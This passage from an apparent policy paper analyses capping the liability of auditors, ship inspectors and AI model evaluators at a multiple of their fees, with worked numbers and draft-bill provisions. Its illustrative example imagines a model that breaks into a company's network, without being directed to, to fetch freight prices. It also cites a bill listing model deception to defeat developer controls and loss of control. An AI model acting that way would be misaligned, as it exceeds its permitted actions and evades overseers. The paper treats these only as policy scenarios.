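The Commission's 2007 consultation offered a cap set at a multiple of the auditor's fee, a cap based on the client's market value, a single cap for the whole EU, and proportionate liability, under which an auditor pays for the loss only in proportion to its blame. Of the 85 replies, 66 percent favoured some limit and 29 percent opposed one.

The fee multiple was the most popular of the three caps, supported by 43 percent of respondents. But 30 of the 85 replies came from auditors, and the European Commission noted that the audit profession in particular preferred this option. If the 43 percent refers to all replies, about 37 respondents supported the fee multiple, and most of them may have been auditors. Proportionate liability had more support, with 59 percent calling it the best option.

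Royal NIVRA (2007), the Dutch accountants' institute, argued for capping auditors' liability at a multiple of their fees because riskier clients need more audit work and pay higher fees, so the cap rises with the risk. The institute thought the fee a better basis than the client's market value, because risk also depends on a company's internal controls, its managers' attitude and the complexity of its business. European law was also about to require companies to disclose their audit fees, so anyone would be able to work out the cap.

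Riskier clients tend to pay higher fees, but fees also change over time for reasons unrelated to risk. *Limiting Auditors' Liability* (Free 1999) reports that the average audit fee in Australia fell from A$1.13 per A$1,000 of the client's assets in 1982 to A$0.60 in 1995, as auditors competed harder on price and used computers to do more of the work. A cap of ten times the fee would have fallen from 1.1 percent of the client's assets to 0.6 percent, although the assets had not become any safer. In the United States, audit fees rose by 271 percent between 2001 and 2006, partly because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron, required more work. A cap set at a fixed multiple of fees would have nearly quadrupled in those five years without Congress deciding to raise it. A legislature that adopts a multiple should therefore review it whenever the price of the work changes sharply.

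The main objection in the consultation was that a cap based on audit fees alone invites "fee dumping", the shift of charges from auditing to consulting. The incentive grows with the auditor's chance of having to pay damages. If the cap is ten times audit fees, an honest auditor with a 1 percent chance of paying saves €10,000 in expected damages by moving €100,000 of its price from auditing to consulting. An acquiescing auditor with a 31 percent chance saves €310,000, so it would gain even if it gave up the €100,000 altogether.

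*Limiting Audit Firms' Liability* supports combining a fee multiple with a fixed cap, provided that the multiple also counts fees for non-audit services, so that firms gain nothing by shifting charges between services. British critics, as summarised in Mondaq's *The Company Law Reform Bill Auditors' Liability and Audit Quality Part 2*, said that a cap based on the fee from a particular client would not favour large audit firms but might weaken the incentive to maintain or improve quality. This could happen because extra checking raises the fee and therefore the cap. With a multiple of ten and a 1 percent chance of paying, strict liability acts like a 10 percent tax on extra checking, though the auditor recovers some of that if the work prevents failures. A careful auditor would not pay this tax under a negligence rule.

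The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation concerning the limitation of the civil liability of statutory auditors* (June 2008) called on member states to limit the liability of listed companies' auditors by a fixed amount or a formula, by proportionate liability, or by an agreement between the auditor and the company. A multiple of the fee would qualify as a formula. The recommendation was non-binding and left the choice of method to member states, because countries with caps did not want to replace them and many others did not want a cap imposed on them. The limit was not to apply to intentional breaches of duty or prevent injured parties from being "fairly compensated", a term the document did not define.

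In 2004, the British government decided against a cap on auditors' liability, after the competition authority advised that one would do little for competition (Hansard, 2004). The Companies Act 2006 then allowed auditors to negotiate a limit with each client, subject to shareholders' approval and a court's power to override terms that were not fair and reasonable. The CFO's *In proportion* describes draft guidance from the Financial Reporting Council that listed a multiple of audit fees as one way to set the limit. But major investors told the council that they would not accept a cap in any form. A fee multiple was therefore legal, but it would have been hard to get shareholders to approve one.

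Their resistance suggests that a fee multiple would have to come from legislation, and there are other reasons not to leave it to contracts. Royal NIVRA warned that a cap without a statutory basis might compromise an auditor's independence under American rules if the client's shares also traded in the United States. According to Mondaq's summary, company managers might not always be willing or able to resist a low cap proposed by their auditor. Coffee had the same fear about negotiated percentages.

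In the United States, the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation suggested in November 2006 that Congress consider a cap on auditors' liability based on a multiple of audit fees. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, declined in January 2008 to recommend any cap because the business community did not agree on one.

*Auditors' Multi-Layered Liability Regime* (Giudici, 2010) calls the European recommendation bad policy because it assumes that auditors already face too much liability. An auditor can owe damages to the company it audits, to lenders and other outsiders who relied on the accounts, to buyers in a share offering, and to investors who later trade the shares among themselves. Giudici argues that there is an economic case for a compulsory limit only on liability to this last group, and that nobody can work out the best total when the liabilities overlap.

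The argument for treating trading losses differently is that much of what an investor loses by buying a share at an inflated price goes to another investor, the seller, so the damage to society is smaller than the total that buyers could claim. By contrast, when a lender advances money to a bankrupt company on the strength of false accounts, the company may have wasted the money. If this is right, a low multiple weakens incentives less when the victims are traders than when they are lenders, and a legislature could set a higher multiple for lenders' claims. Giudici cautions that even the case for limiting traders' claims needs many qualifications.

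The Commission responded to worries about quality by arguing that regular inspections by public regulators were a better guarantee than unlimited liability, according to a set of answers reproduced by IAS Plus. The 2006 directive on audits required independent inspections at least every six years, and at least every three for the auditors of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. Because European caps were accompanied by these inspections, their record offers little evidence of how a capped gatekeeper would behave in a field without inspectors.

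### Multiples for Australian professionals and ship inspectors

Australia has used fee multiples more directly. New South Wales passed a Professional Standards Act in 1994, and the other states later adopted similar laws, although in 1999 Free still counted Australia among the few developed countries where auditors' liability was unlimited. Under these laws, a professional body can apply for a scheme that limits its members' liability. A scheme may set the limit as a multiple of the fee for the work, and some accountants' schemes have done so. The limits do not apply to fraud or dishonesty, and they cannot reduce liability below a statutory minimum. That minimum matters most for small jobs, where a multiple of the fee might not cover the cost of the lawsuit.

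The Australian schemes limit a professional's liability only if the professional has insurance or business assets at least equal to the limit. This deals with the judgment-proof problem, because only firms that can pay up to the limit benefit from it. Each scheme also expires after a fixed period unless the authorities renew it, which forces a regular review of the amounts. Both features would suit a strict liability rule, although the schemes mostly limit claims for negligence.

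Ship inspectors have used their standard terms to cap their liability at a multiple of their fees. Classification societies are private organisations that inspect ships and certify that they meet technical rules. The shipowner pays, while insurers, cargo owners and governments rely on the certificate. For years the Norwegian society Det Norske Veritas printed a clause in its rule books that limited compensation for its negligence to ten times the fee for the service, up to a maximum of $2 million. The multiple is the same as in Coffee's example, but the $2 million maximum applies once the fee exceeds $200,000. The society chose these terms itself, so they show what an inspector is willing to offer, which may be much less than the people relying on its certificates need.

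Without a cap on liability, a court may decide that the inspector owes nothing. In *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping*, the owner of a cruise ship that sank after striking a rock in 1984 sued the society that had certified the ship. The society had charged about $85,000, and the owner claimed about $264 million, roughly 3,100 times the fee. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled for the society. It treated the gap between the fee and the claim as strong evidence that the parties never meant the society to take on such a liability.

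The owner was the society's client and was responsible for the ship's condition, so it had a weaker claim than an outsider who relied on the certificate. But the court's reasoning about the fee could hurt outsiders too, because it treats a small fee as a reason to impose no liability at all. A statutory cap of ten times the fee would have limited liability to $850,000. That is about 0.3 percent of the claim, so it would hardly have compensated the owner, but the society would have owed much more than it earned from the certificate.

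## What a fee multiple yields for AI evaluators

In the *Sundance* case, the shipowner's claim was about 3,100 times the inspector's fee. The ratio of claim to fee could be far higher for an AI evaluator, because a model can do more damage than the loss of one ship and some evaluators charge developers nothing. The effect of Coffee's rule on AI evaluators therefore depends on who pays them and how much.

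### Who pays for evaluations

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that evaluators generally combine donations with payments from frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Evaluators differ widely in how much they get from each source.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, takes no money from AI companies. Donors provide nearly all its income, and a contract to advise the European AI Office brings in a small amount. It refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and in October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access" to the company.

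Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, generally asks developers to pay the market price for its work. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) rules out payment that depends on the results, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates. In January 2026 Apollo became a for-profit company with outside investors because, it said, a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). Philanthropy still pays for part of its research.

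FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, combines the two approaches. According to its *We are committed to transparency*, it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical but limits this income to 10 percent of its annual revenue.

Large commercial firms are also entering the market. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Legislation could make such payments routine. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026). Developers would typically choose and pay the verifier, as companies do with their auditors.

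Other evaluators are publicly funded. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, and its American counterpart has substantially less. A rule for private gatekeepers would not cover these institutes.

Evaluators and developers rarely reveal what an evaluation costs. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. FAR.AI's funding allows a rough upper estimate of its fees from developers. It secured over $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Even if $30 million arrived in a single year, the 10 percent limit would let FAR.AI earn only about $3.3 million from all developers combined.

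Labour costs give another rough guide to fees. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, notes that METR competes directly with AI companies for staff, which makes good evaluators expensive. If each one costs $500,000 a year including overheads, three people cost about $87,000 for three weeks, and six people cost $3 million for a year. A thorough audit of a whole company could cost more. The calculations below use fees of $100,000 to $10 million, an illustrative range based on this arithmetic rather than on reported prices.

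### A fee of zero

METR usually charges no fee for its evaluations, and without a fee it would owe nothing under Coffee's rule if it wrongly vouched for a dangerous model, whatever the multiple. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists both METR and Apollo Research among the four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. If each keeps to its usual policy on pay, Apollo could owe ten times its fee for a mistake about a model, while METR would owe nothing for the same mistake.

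This difference is partly justified, because METR has no fees to protect by going along with a developer. But a developer can punish an unpaid evaluator in other ways. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models, which may pressure them to soften their conclusions.

The earlier formula can include such benefits by adding their annual value, B, to the fee, F. An evaluator that refuses to acquiesce then risks losing k(F + B), so the minimum multiple of the fee rises from k/(p1 − p0) to k(1 + B/F)/(p1 − p0). With three years at stake and a 30-point increase in the payout probability, an evaluator that receives a $100,000 fee and $600,000 in other benefits needs a multiple of 70 instead of 10. For a given value of other benefits, the required multiple rises as the fee falls, and no multiple is enough when the fee is zero.

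A developer and an evaluator could exploit this by agreeing on a token fee and paying the rest in another form. Existing norms prohibit some obvious ways of doing this. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, holds that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic adds that evaluators should hold no equity in those companies. But these norms are voluntary, and they allow free access and computing credits.

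### Credits, access and donations as substitutes

Computing credits, which let an evaluator run a developer's models for free, are the easiest of these benefits to price. A developer can openly offer them instead of cash. According to the marketing agency Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates outside assessors with either funding or subsidised computing.

A theft in March 2026 showed how much such credits can be worth. Attackers stole a key to one of METR's accounts and used it to run public models for three weeks. The key had no spending limit, and METR (2026) valued the credits they used at approximately $600,000. The developer had granted the credits for free, but if the law treated their value as a fee, METR's cap would be $6 million.

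The figure is a poor measure of what METR gains from the developer, because it records what thieves used in three weeks, not what METR uses in a year. It also uses the price charged to paying customers, at which METR might have bought far less. A better measure is what an evaluator would spend on computing if it had to pay. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant that the research nonprofit received in July 2026 to pay for computing. An evaluator that buys computing with such a grant has less to fear from a developer, which cannot take the money away. A rule meant to discourage acquiescence should therefore count credits from the client but not computing bought with a donor's money.

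Counting every credit would discourage testing, because extra credits would raise the cap just as a higher fee does. Credits spent on testing the client's own model are more like an auditor's access to the client's books than like pay. METR also uses free credits for its own research and engineering, and those credits are a benefit to it. A statute could count only the credits that an evaluator may spend on its own work, but it would then have to require separate records.

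Access to unreleased models has no market price, because developers do not sell it to the public. The physical support that comes with it is easier to value. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the METR team with company equipment and workspace, but these are worth little compared with access to the company's internal systems. If a court did price that access, the evaluators with the deepest access would face the highest caps. They would then have a reason to ask for less access, which would make their evaluations worse.

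A cap based on donations could be substantial, since ten times METR's $71 million is $710 million. But donations fund all of an evaluator's work, not just the assessment of one client, so such a cap has the same defect as one based on an auditor's total revenue. Donations also fluctuate, and a proposal in Tech Policy Press for a shared assessment fund calls philanthropic support "unpredictable". A good year of fundraising would raise an evaluator's cap even if the models it tested were no more dangerous than before.

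Some donations may resemble indirect payments from developers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators, and argues that receiving the money through a charity does not make an evaluator independent. The argument is about structure and public trust, and Bak-Coleman offers no case in which a donor changed a finding. Still, such donations could fall outside the definition of the fee, because a statute that counts payments from companies under common control with the client would miss a gift from someone who owns 5 percent of the client. To cover these gifts, the statute would need to set a shareholding threshold and require donors to disclose their holdings.

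### Ten-times caps and possible harms

The table shows the liability caps that a multiple of ten would produce for evaluators that do charge. The last three columns give the largest share of the harm the evaluator could have to pay for.

| Annual fee | Cap | Harm of $10 million | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $100,000 | $1 million | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
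| $1 million | $10 million | 100% | 1% | 0.001% |
| $10 million | $100 million | 100% | 10% | 0.01% |

With a cap of ten times fees, a $1 million fee yields up to $10 million in liability, which would fully cover a $10 million incident but only 1 percent of a $1 billion harm. Large auditors would face higher caps because their clients pay them more. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a cap of ten times the total would be $520 million.

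The possible harm could exceed a trillion dollars. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and warns that a catastrophe involving AI could cost as much or more. Every cap in the table would cover a negligible share of such losses. Whether a cap could still deter acquiescence depends on how likely a payout is.

### Frequent, moderate incidents

Suppose an evaluator charges $1 million a year to certify that a developer's AI office assistant protects its users' files. Failures are fairly common, and a bad one costs users tens of millions of dollars. With the illustrative numbers from the audit example (k = 3, u = 20%, p0 = 1% and p1 − p0 = 30%), the minimum multiple is again 3/0.3 = 10, and the maximum at current prices is 0.2/0.01 = 20.

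A multiple of 15 would suit this evaluator. Acquiescing would cost it $4.5 million on average, more than the $3 million of business it would protect. If it worked honestly, it would expect to pay $150,000 a year in damages, less than its $200,000 profit.

The result assumes that losses reach the cap. If an incident costs only $2 million, a 30-point increase in the chance of paying for it raises the evaluator's expected liability by only $600,000, which is too little to deter acquiescence. But a flaw in a widely used AI product can cause the same kind of incident many times. Eight $2 million incidents would total $16 million, exceeding the $15 million cap. The statute should therefore count all losses from one faulty approval together.

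The evaluator also needs to have more than $10 million of its own assets at risk. FAR.AI's limit on developers' payments would help, because if no client can provide more than a tenth of an evaluator's revenue, assets equal to about one year's revenue are enough.

The weakest assumption is that honest evaluators would rarely have to pay. If acquiescence still adds 30 points, no multiple satisfies both the minimum and the maximum once p0 exceeds 2 percent. Brundage and colleagues observe that failures are often hard to identify through evaluations and that testers usually have a few weeks at most, so p0 could well be higher. If it were 5 percent, honest evaluators would lose money at any multiple above four unless they raised their fees.

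Evaluators could probably raise their fees. At a multiple of ten, the fee would be $1.6 million, the same as for the riskier audit client in the earlier example. Weil notes that the industry raises tens of billions of dollars for computing, so few frontier developers would abandon a required evaluation over an extra $600,000, though a start-up selling a small product might.

### A rare catastrophe

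Now suppose the evaluator checks whether a model could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It still charges $1 million a year, with the same profit margin and the same three years of fees at stake. Suppose also, again for illustration, that honest work leaves a 0.01 percent chance of a payout and acquiescence raises that chance by 0.1 percentage points.

To deter acquiescence, the multiple must now exceed 3/0.001, or 3,000. At its current price, an honest evaluator can bear a multiple of at most 0.2/0.0001, or 2,000. At a multiple of 2,000, acquiescing costs the evaluator $2 million on average and protects $3 million of business, so it acquiesces. At slightly more than 3,000, an honest evaluator's expected damages exceed $300,000 a year, which is more than its $200,000 profit.

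A modest price increase would resolve this conflict. At a multiple of 3,000, the evaluator would need to charge about $1.14 million instead of $1 million, which a frontier developer would hardly notice.

The evaluator's inability to pay is a much more serious problem. A multiple of 3,000 means a cap of $3 billion on the original fee and $3.4 billion on the higher one. Suppose the most the evaluator could lose is $71 million, the amount METR raised in six months. A 0.1-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing it costs the evaluator $71,000 on average, a small fraction of the $3 million in fees it protects by acquiescing. Raising the multiple above 71 would not deter the evaluator any further, because it could not pay the extra liability.

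Even an evaluator that could pay $3 billion would take too little care. A $50,000 test that reduces the chance of the catastrophe by one in a million would save society $1 million on average, but it would save the evaluator only $3,000 in expected damages with a $3 billion cap, and only $10 with a $10 million cap. The evaluator would run the test to avoid damages only if its cap exceeded $50 billion.

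Insurance does not remove the problem. Weil, who wants to require developers to carry liability insurance, concedes that extreme risks would hardly affect the premium, because an insurer that could not pay for a catastrophe has no more at stake than a paid auditor. An insurer covering the evaluator would be in the same position.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The field is too young to have a claims history, so nobody can estimate these probabilities with much confidence. The next table changes one assumption at a time and holds fees fixed.

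| Assumption | Moderate incidents: minimum | Moderate incidents: maximum | Catastrophe: minimum | Catastrophe: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10 | 20 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Evaluator loses only its profit when a client leaves (k = 0.6) | 2 | 20 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Five years of fees at stake (k = 5) | 16.7 | 20 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| p0 three times as high, p1 − p0 unchanged | 10 | 6.7 | 3,000 | 667 |
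| Both payout probabilities halved | 20 | 40 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

The number of years at stake could be small or large. Apollo Research describes demand for evaluations as growing quickly, so an evaluator that loses one developer may soon find other work for its staff and lose little more than its profit. But only a few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that specialises in those models might not replace a lost client for years. The client could also withdraw credits and access.

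The last row allows for victims who have a valid claim but never collect. Weil warns that some catastrophes could leave the legal system unable to function. That would lower both p0 and p1, so every multiple would have to rise.

The original catastrophe example has no workable multiple partly because catastrophes are rare and partly because acquiescence adds only ten times p0 to the chance of a payout, compared with thirty times p0 in the example with moderate incidents. If acquiescence also added thirty times p0 in the catastrophe example, or 0.3 percentage points, any multiple between 1,000 and 2,000 would work at current prices. So evaluators that can reliably tell dangerous models from safe ones could in principle operate under a fee multiple even when disasters are very rare.

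Evaluators would still have to be able to pay. The lowest catastrophe minimum in the table is a multiple of 600, or $600 million on a $1 million fee. A smaller fee lowers the amount in proportion, but at the original multiple of 3,000, an evaluator that charged $100,000 would need $300 million. Large commercial firms have more to lose than nonprofits, but the $3 billion in the main example is several times €540 million, the most that Ewert thought the strongest of the big four British audit firms could pay beyond its insurance and survive.

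## When an AI evaluator would have to pay

Under Coffee's rule, an auditor owes money when the accounts it certified prove false in a way that makes its client liable. For AI evaluators, it is less settled which event should trigger payment. A statute could make an evaluator pay when the developer pays for harm done by a model the evaluator passed, when an incident listed in the statute occurs, or when the evaluator's risk estimates prove too low over many cases. The choice affects how often evaluators pay, who receives the money and how large the multiple of fees has to be.

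Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year, and the law caps the evaluator's liability at ten times that fee. In January the evaluator tests whether a new model can break into a company's network without human help, and approves the model. In September a customer asks the model to collect freight prices, and the model breaks into a logistics company's systems to get them. The systems are down for two weeks, and the company loses $40 million.

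### Payment when the developer pays

The trigger closest to Coffee's proposal is the developer's liability. The logistics company sues the developer, and if the developer has to pay, the evaluator owes up to $10 million as well. The first lawsuit will already have dealt with what the model did and the losses it caused.

The evaluator's liability is then only as strict as the developer's. If the logistics company has to prove that the developer was careless, a developer that took sensible precautions owes nothing, and neither does the evaluator, even though its pass was wrong. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make this trigger more useful. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

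An evaluator's approval may also help the developer avoid liability. Under the European Union's new product liability rules, courts must presume that a product was defective if the victim would find this excessively difficult to prove. Langenbucher notes that a gatekeeper's documentation can help the manufacturer rebut that presumption. The original version of California's SB 813, a bill that failed, would have gone further by giving developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified the model. Under such a law, a mistaken pass would protect the developer from the victim's claim, and with this trigger it would protect the evaluator too.

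Settlements need a separate rule. Suppose the developer expects to win but pays the logistics company $200,000 to avoid a trial. If any settlement makes the evaluator liable for the full loss up to its cap, the evaluator owes $10 million, 50 times what its client paid. The statute could limit the evaluator's share to the amount of the settlement. It should also let the evaluator contest whether its tests covered the harm, because the evaluator has no say in what the developer agrees to. As with Partnoy's percentage scheme, the evaluator's liability should be triggered by what the developer owes, since a bankrupt developer may pay nothing.

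### Payment when a listed incident occurs

A statute could instead list certain kinds of incident and make the evaluator pay when one occurs within the scope of its tests, whether or not anyone sues the developer. Legislators have begun to write such lists for reporting purposes. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four "critical safety incidents":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft
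- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of the model
- deception by the model to defeat the developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The bill reserves "catastrophic" for incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property loss. The logistics company's $40 million loss is far too small to qualify. The break-in would be on the list only if it counted as a loss of control, a term the bill's definitions leave open.

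A list that triggers liability therefore needs its own wording. In this example, it could cover any case in which a model enters a computer system without permission, no person directs the individual steps, and the owner loses more than $1 million. The evaluator's report would define the scope. If the evaluator had tested the model only against networks with up-to-date software, and the logistics company had left a known security hole unpatched for a year, the evaluator could argue that its pass was still correct.

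An investigator appointed by the regulator could probably settle such points faster than a court could decide a suit against the developer. The investigator would need the developer's logs, so the statute should require developers to keep them and hand them over. Victims would also need to know that an incident had happened. The July bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the government, but the reports are confidential, so victims cannot base claims on them.

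The workable multiple depends on what triggers the payout. Suppose the chance of a damaging break-in is 42 percent if the evaluator acquiesced and 2 percent if it worked honestly, and half of the victims can trace the attack to the model. If a listed incident triggers the payout, the probabilities of paying are 21 percent and 1 percent. With three years of fees at stake and a profit margin of 20 percent for the evaluator, the multiple must be between 15 and 20. If the evaluator pays only when the developer does, and only half of the victims who trace the attack get anything from the developer, both probabilities halve and the range becomes 30 to 40. A multiple of 18 would therefore not deter acquiescence under the developer-based trigger, and a multiple of 35 would make honest evaluators lose money at current prices under the incident-based trigger.

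### Payment when risk estimates prove wrong

A single break-in does not show that the evaluator misjudged the risk. If it had put the chance at 2 percent a year, the September break-in may have been bad luck. Under a third trigger, the evaluator would pay only when incidents across many cases exceed the rate it predicted. This is a looser version of the formula Pacces and Romano proposed for rating agencies.

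Most evaluators have too few cases for this to work. Suppose an evaluator passes 50 models, estimates that each has a 2 percent chance of causing a damaging break-in within a year, and has to pay if three or more do. If its estimates are accurate, it has an 8 percent chance of paying. If the true risk is 6 percent, it has a 42 percent chance of paying nothing. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a specialised evaluator would have far fewer than 50 cases, and its results would be even weaker evidence of whether its estimates were accurate.

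Counting tasks instead of models gives much better evidence. Suppose the evaluator predicts that the model will try to enter a system without permission in one of every 100,000 tasks. After 10 million tasks, there should be about 100 attempts in the logs. If there are 400, luck is not a plausible explanation, unless most came from one customer who kept hitting the same flaw. Most attempts would do little harm, so the payment would make more sense as a fine than as compensation.

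The table shows what the evaluator would owe under each trigger if the facts of the example changed. It assumes that the statute limits the evaluator's payment to the amount of any settlement, and that the third trigger uses the threshold of three models in 50.

| Facts | Developer pays | Listed incident | Estimate proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court orders the developer to pay $40 million | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |
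| A court finds that the developer took enough care | Nothing | $10 million | Nothing |
| The developer settles for $200,000 | $200,000 | $10 million | Nothing |
| Two other models that the evaluator passed cause similar break-ins | Depends on each lawsuit | $10 million for each model | A payment for the whole group |

A listed incident is the best trigger for harm of this kind, because the victim can be compensated without waiting for courts to decide when developers are liable for what their models do. A fine for inaccurate estimates could supplement this trigger where the developer's logs record millions of tasks. The fine would be useless for catastrophes, which are too rare to show whether an estimate was accurate.

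### When the developer has changed the model

Now suppose that in June the developer gave the model a tool for running commands on other companies' servers. The evaluator had tested the model without it. Brundage and colleagues observe that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They recommend that each finding include the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. If the January pass lapsed in June, only the developer would be liable for the break-in.

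Developers adjust their models constantly, so if every adjustment ended the approval, evaluators would hardly ever have to pay. The threshold could come from the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, which defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are adding a feature, releasing the weights, and letting customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further for their own purposes. The new tool would probably qualify, but a small correction to the model's tone would not. After a minor change, the evaluator should remain liable unless it can show that the change caused the harm.

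An evaluator may also learn about a major change and keep quiet to please its client. The July bill requires a licensed evaluator to report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, but an evaluator that avoids rechecking never makes that determination and so never has to report. A liability rule could instead give the evaluator a fixed period, starting when the developer notifies it of the change, to retest the model or withdraw its approval. If it did neither, it would be liable for the changed model too. If the developer hid the change, the developer should pay the evaluator's $10 million in addition to its own damages.

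### Several evaluators and reports without a pass

If one evaluator tests whether a model can break into networks and another tests whether it deceives its users, only the first should pay for the break-in. If two evaluators tested the model's ability to break in and charged $1 million and $200,000, their caps would be $10 million and $2 million. The logistics company could then collect $12 million of its $40 million loss. If the company had lost only $6 million, the two evaluators could split the loss in proportion to their caps, paying $5 million and $1 million. An evaluator that had warned of the danger should owe nothing.

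A developer could divide the testing so finely that no evaluator's scope included the incident. The July bill's rule on subcontractors would help, because a licensed evaluator may hand parts of an assessment to specialists but remains fully responsible for the whole. If liability is capped at a multiple of fees, the lead evaluator's cap should be based on the whole contract price. Otherwise, with a cap of ten times fees, an evaluator that kept $100,000 of a $1 million contract and passed on the rest would reduce its cap from $10 million to $1 million.

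An evaluator may also publish results without saying whether the model is safe enough to release. Suppose it accurately reported that the model had broken into 6 of 20 test networks, and the developer released the model anyway. The evaluator should not have to pay, because its report was accurate and it did not approve the release. The July bill has a similar rule for licences. The regulator must revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator verified fail to meet the required level of safety. But the evaluator keeps its licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure happened because the developer did not make them.

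A harder case is a report that the model broke into none of the 20 networks, when a fault in the testing software had kept it from reaching them. The report gives no overall verdict, but the developer quotes the result when it launches the model. If only an explicit pass creates liability, this evaluator owes nothing, and others will word their reports the same way. If any false finding creates liability, evaluators will publish fewer findings, including warnings. A statute could avoid both outcomes by requiring one evaluator to give an explicit verdict before release and making it liable only for that verdict.

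The July bill requires the licensed evaluator to sign an opinion on whether the developer's response to its recommendations is adequate to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a break-in does not prove the opinion false. The signed opinion could identify which evaluator is responsible for the model, but the statute would still need to list the incidents for which that evaluator pays.

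### Langenbucher's case against strict liability for AI

Langenbucher wrote in May 2026 that even modified strict liability has "rarely been advanced" for AI gatekeepers, and that the debate has been almost entirely about accrediting them in advance. She argues that the standard objections to strict liability are stronger for AI gatekeepers than for auditors. Her category of gatekeepers covers audit firms that check AI systems, start-ups that test hiring software for bias, and officially accredited certifiers. Some of her objections are more persuasive for those firms than for an evaluator that tests whether a model can break into computer networks.

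Her main objection is that the standards are unsettled. Researchers disagree about what "fairness" or "explainability" means, AI laws are vague and still changing, and evaluators often have to make forecasts that others will judge by benchmarks chosen later. The obvious reply is that strict liability does not require a standard of care. A court will have trouble applying negligence if it cannot say what careful testing involves, as the PIP litigation showed.

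That reply works only if everyone can recognise the failure itself. It is a question of fact whether a model entered a company's systems without permission, but whether hiring software was fair depends on the definition of fairness, which a court would have to choose after the evaluator had finished its work. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software and specifies a measure called the impact ratio, which Langenbucher says captures some kinds of discrimination and misses others. The law could reasonably hold an evaluator strictly liable for getting that ratio wrong, but not for certifying that the software is fair.

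She also argues that unclear rules make lawsuits unpredictable and insurance expensive. She quotes Judge Benjamin Cardozo's classic 1931 warning about liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A fee multiple fixes the amount, and an expiry date on each approval would limit the time. Anyone might still be a victim, but the number of victims would affect only each one's share of a fixed sum.

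The cap addresses the fear of ruin, but much of the complaint about cost remains because the insurer would still not know how often evaluators will have to pay. If it thinks the annual chance of a $10 million payout is between 0.5 and 5 percent, the expected cost is between $50,000 and $500,000, and it will probably charge near the top of that range until it has seen some claims. A frontier developer could easily pay the higher price for an evaluation, but a start-up that wants its hiring tool certified might not be able to.

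Access is a harder problem. Evaluators usually see only the part of a model or its data that bears on a narrow question, so Langenbucher doubts they are the party that can prevent harm most cheaply. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance an audit could provide. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible, could they rule out significant deception by the company.

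Strict liability would give evaluators a reason to demand more access and to refuse to pass a model they could not examine properly. But an evaluator that depends on a handful of developers may be unable to refuse, so the law would have to give it a right of access. The July bill would entitle licensed evaluators to all information reasonably necessary for the assessment and require them to describe any material limits in their reports. A liability statute could also let an evaluator recover its payment from a developer that lied to it. An evaluator that knew the truth could not claim to have been deceived, so this would not encourage evaluators to go along with a lie.

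Langenbucher expects the public to read a narrow certificate as approval of the whole product. In a June summary of the argument, she adds that evaluators could face lawsuits they cannot reasonably defend and would monitor excessively in response. If evaluators are liable only for incidents within the tested scope, they do not have to pay for everything the public imagines they checked, and they have a good reason to state the scope prominently. They also have a reason to make it as narrow as possible, so the regulator would have to set a minimum scope, such as a list of attacks that every cyberattack evaluation must include.

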